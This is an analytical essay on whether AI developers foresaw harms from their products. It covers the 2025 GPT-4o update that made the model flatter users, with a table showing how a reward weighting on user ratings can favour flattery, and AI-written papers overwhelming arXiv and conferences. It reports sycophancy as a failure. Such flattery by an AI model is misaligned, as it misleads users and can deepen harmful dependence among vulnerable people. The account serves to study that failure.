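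The fault probably came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce more of the replies that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The table uses invented scores and weights to show how this can happen.

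| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Total if the main signal counts for 80% | Total if it counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

With the first weighting, training favours the candid reply, and with the second it favours the flattering one, although neither reply has changed.

OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI put the favourable results ahead of these impressions and launched the update. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

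OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. In the system card for the original GPT-4o, published in August 2024, OpenAI had also warned that users might form social relationships with the model and need less human contact. In March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published studies of how people use ChatGPT emotionally. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) lists these studies beside the company's first statement on the failure. So OpenAI had named the problem and begun developing ways to measure it, but had not made that research part of its release process.

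The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault, because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI's first statement, as the forum post quotes it, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A small trial can also miss rare harms. If one user in 10,000 were vulnerable enough that a flattering reply could do serious damage, a trial with 20,000 people would include about two such users, while 500 million weekly users would include 50,000.

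OpenAI corrected this mistake much faster than it had responded to the essay problem. By Sunday 27 April its staff could see the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed its standing instructions. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the figures look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try models early. Some of this work has lasted, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 includes a test for emotional reliance.

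OpenAI could remove the flattery because the fault was in its own model, but restoring an old version does not end a user's dependence on a chatbot. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the update was prompted by a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Such stories show that the harm is possible, but not how common it is. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, then more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It is unclear how many of them the April update affected, or how many would have become attached without it.

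### Papers that their authors may not understand

Scientific papers have long been evidence that their authors understand the subject, much as essays were for students. In 2026 researchers began to lose that evidence too. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". As with essays, this is a problem even when the AI's work is good, because an author who cannot explain a correct proof is of little use to an audience that has come to learn from it.

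arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, is also under strain. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the next two. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, roughly 15,700 fewer than it did. Boboris names AI as a driver of the increase, though it may not account for the whole difference.

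From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while the archive works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time. So other authors' papers could wait days or weeks. The archive had already stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. In January 2026 it made it harder for new authors to join, and in May it announced one-year bans for careless AI-written work.

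Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate grew by only about 1%. The limit was also unlikely to reduce the total much if most authors were already below it. About 21,000 people sending two papers each would reach the October figure. The limit may still have helped moderators by spreading the papers over more authors, but the total doesn't measure this spread.

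STOC chose rules that test understanding more directly. Each author may submit at most five papers, which the organisers publish under the authors' names. An author must also explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but an author must appear and speak. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The rules resemble a university's decision to question students about their coursework instead of banning chatbots, and both approaches can take up a lot of assessors' time. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last almost 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee.

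Outsiders had foreseen parts of this. Dehouche warned in 2021 that GPT-3 threatened the integrity of academic publishing. Yanan Sui, a workshop chair for the 2026 edition of the machine-learning conference ICLR, told Scientific American that AI-written papers would "probably" make things much worse, and that journals and conferences usually had no reliable way to detect them. Submissions to ICLR then rose from 20,000 to 60,000 for its next edition. In August 2026, Feige's *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* proposed changing how conferences sort papers, because work done almost entirely by AI was increasingly good enough for leading conferences.

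In January 2026, OpenAI released Prism, a free workspace for writing papers with its GPT-5.2 model. The announcement, *Introducing Prism* (2026), predicted that AI would change science that year as much as it had changed software development in 2025. This forecast gave a date and was broadly right, but it covered only the benefits, such as faster drafting and wider access. The announcement mentions arXiv as a place to find papers to cite but does not mention that its moderators would have to deal with more submissions. Raphael Wimmer, a computer scientist at the University of Regensburg, soon used Prism to write up an experiment he had never performed, in 54 seconds. Techdirt's *OpenAI’s New Scientific Writing And Collaboration Workspace ‘Prism’ Raises Fears* reported that researchers expected the tool to add to a flood of weak papers.

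Prism may have caused only a small part of the increase, since authors had many other AI tools and submissions were already growing quickly. But OpenAI could have known that faster writing would mean more reviewing, even without predicting Prism's exact share. There is no public record of any developer warning arXiv or the conferences, although ChatGPT had already shown by then that easily produced text can overload the people who have to judge it.

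### The five cases together

The table scores the developers' own forecasts, so it leaves out warnings that came only from others.

| Case | Named | Sized | Dated | Warned | Changed before release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Yes, in 2020 | No | No | Four words in a research paper | No | Misuse forecast correctly, scale missed |
| Election disinformation | Yes, from 2019 | No | No | Publicly and often | GPT-2 delayed | Misuse forecast correctly, large effect in 2024 a false alarm |
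| Employment | Yes | Exposed tasks, not lost jobs | No | In a public paper | No known change | Undecided |
| Flattery and dependence | Yes | Not before the update | No | In general terms, but not about the update | No, but withdrawn within days | Missed despite hints |
| Scholarly publishing | Only the benefits | No | Benefits expected in 2026 | No | No known change | Strain on reviewers missed |

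Developers were best at naming a danger when they could picture an attacker, such as a propagandist, and worse when the harm came from ordinary users getting what they wanted. A student is happy with a good essay, a lonely user may enjoy being flattered, and a researcher is glad to finish a paper sooner. All three would look like successes if measured by ratings, sales and repeat visits. Five hand-picked cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that developers should be more suspicious when a new product is popular and someone else has to deal with what its users produce.

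The cases also differ in that, before AI, students and researchers were held back by the writing itself, while propagandists mainly lacked readers who would believe them. In 2019, a developer could have asked what held each group back without knowing anything about future models, and it would have found more reason to worry about coursework than about elections.

### Harms that developers prevent

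These cases are a poor guide to how often developers foresee harm, because a harm that someone prevents rarely becomes well known. Suppose a series of releases would cause 100 harms if nobody intervened, and developers foresee 50 of them and prevent 30. The public then sees 70 harms, of which developers foresaw 20, and concludes that developers foresee 29% of harms rather than 50%. People are also more likely to remember the 50 that developers missed, because surprises make better stories.

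The opposite mistake is to credit precautions with preventing a harm that would not have happened even without them. Disinformation in 2024 could be an example. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the leading candidates in the month before the American election. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and that a federal agency had given election officials a guide to dealing with it. These measures may have stopped some fakes, though many of the refused requests were probably jokes. But Kapoor and Narayanan found that AI also had less effect than people had feared in other countries that voted that year, and anyone refused an image could have made a similar fake cheaply by other means. Precautions therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the gap between the forecasts and the outcome.

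Good decisions inside a company are also harder to learn about than bad ones. OpenAI explained its GPT-4o mistake in detail because millions of people had already seen the result. If it had listened to its testers and held the update back, it would have had little reason to publish anything. SecureBio's published account of the fault it found in GPT-6.2 Astra is a rare exception.

Researchers could get a fairer estimate by starting with the forecasts instead of the famous outcomes. They could take every risk in an old document, such as the twelve areas in the GPT-4 system card, and record what happened in each, even if nothing did. To count the effects that nobody had listed, they would also need to look separately at schools, courts, journals and other institutions that use the product. Developers could help by disclosing which updates they delayed or changed, when and why, once the details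 no longer pose a security risk.
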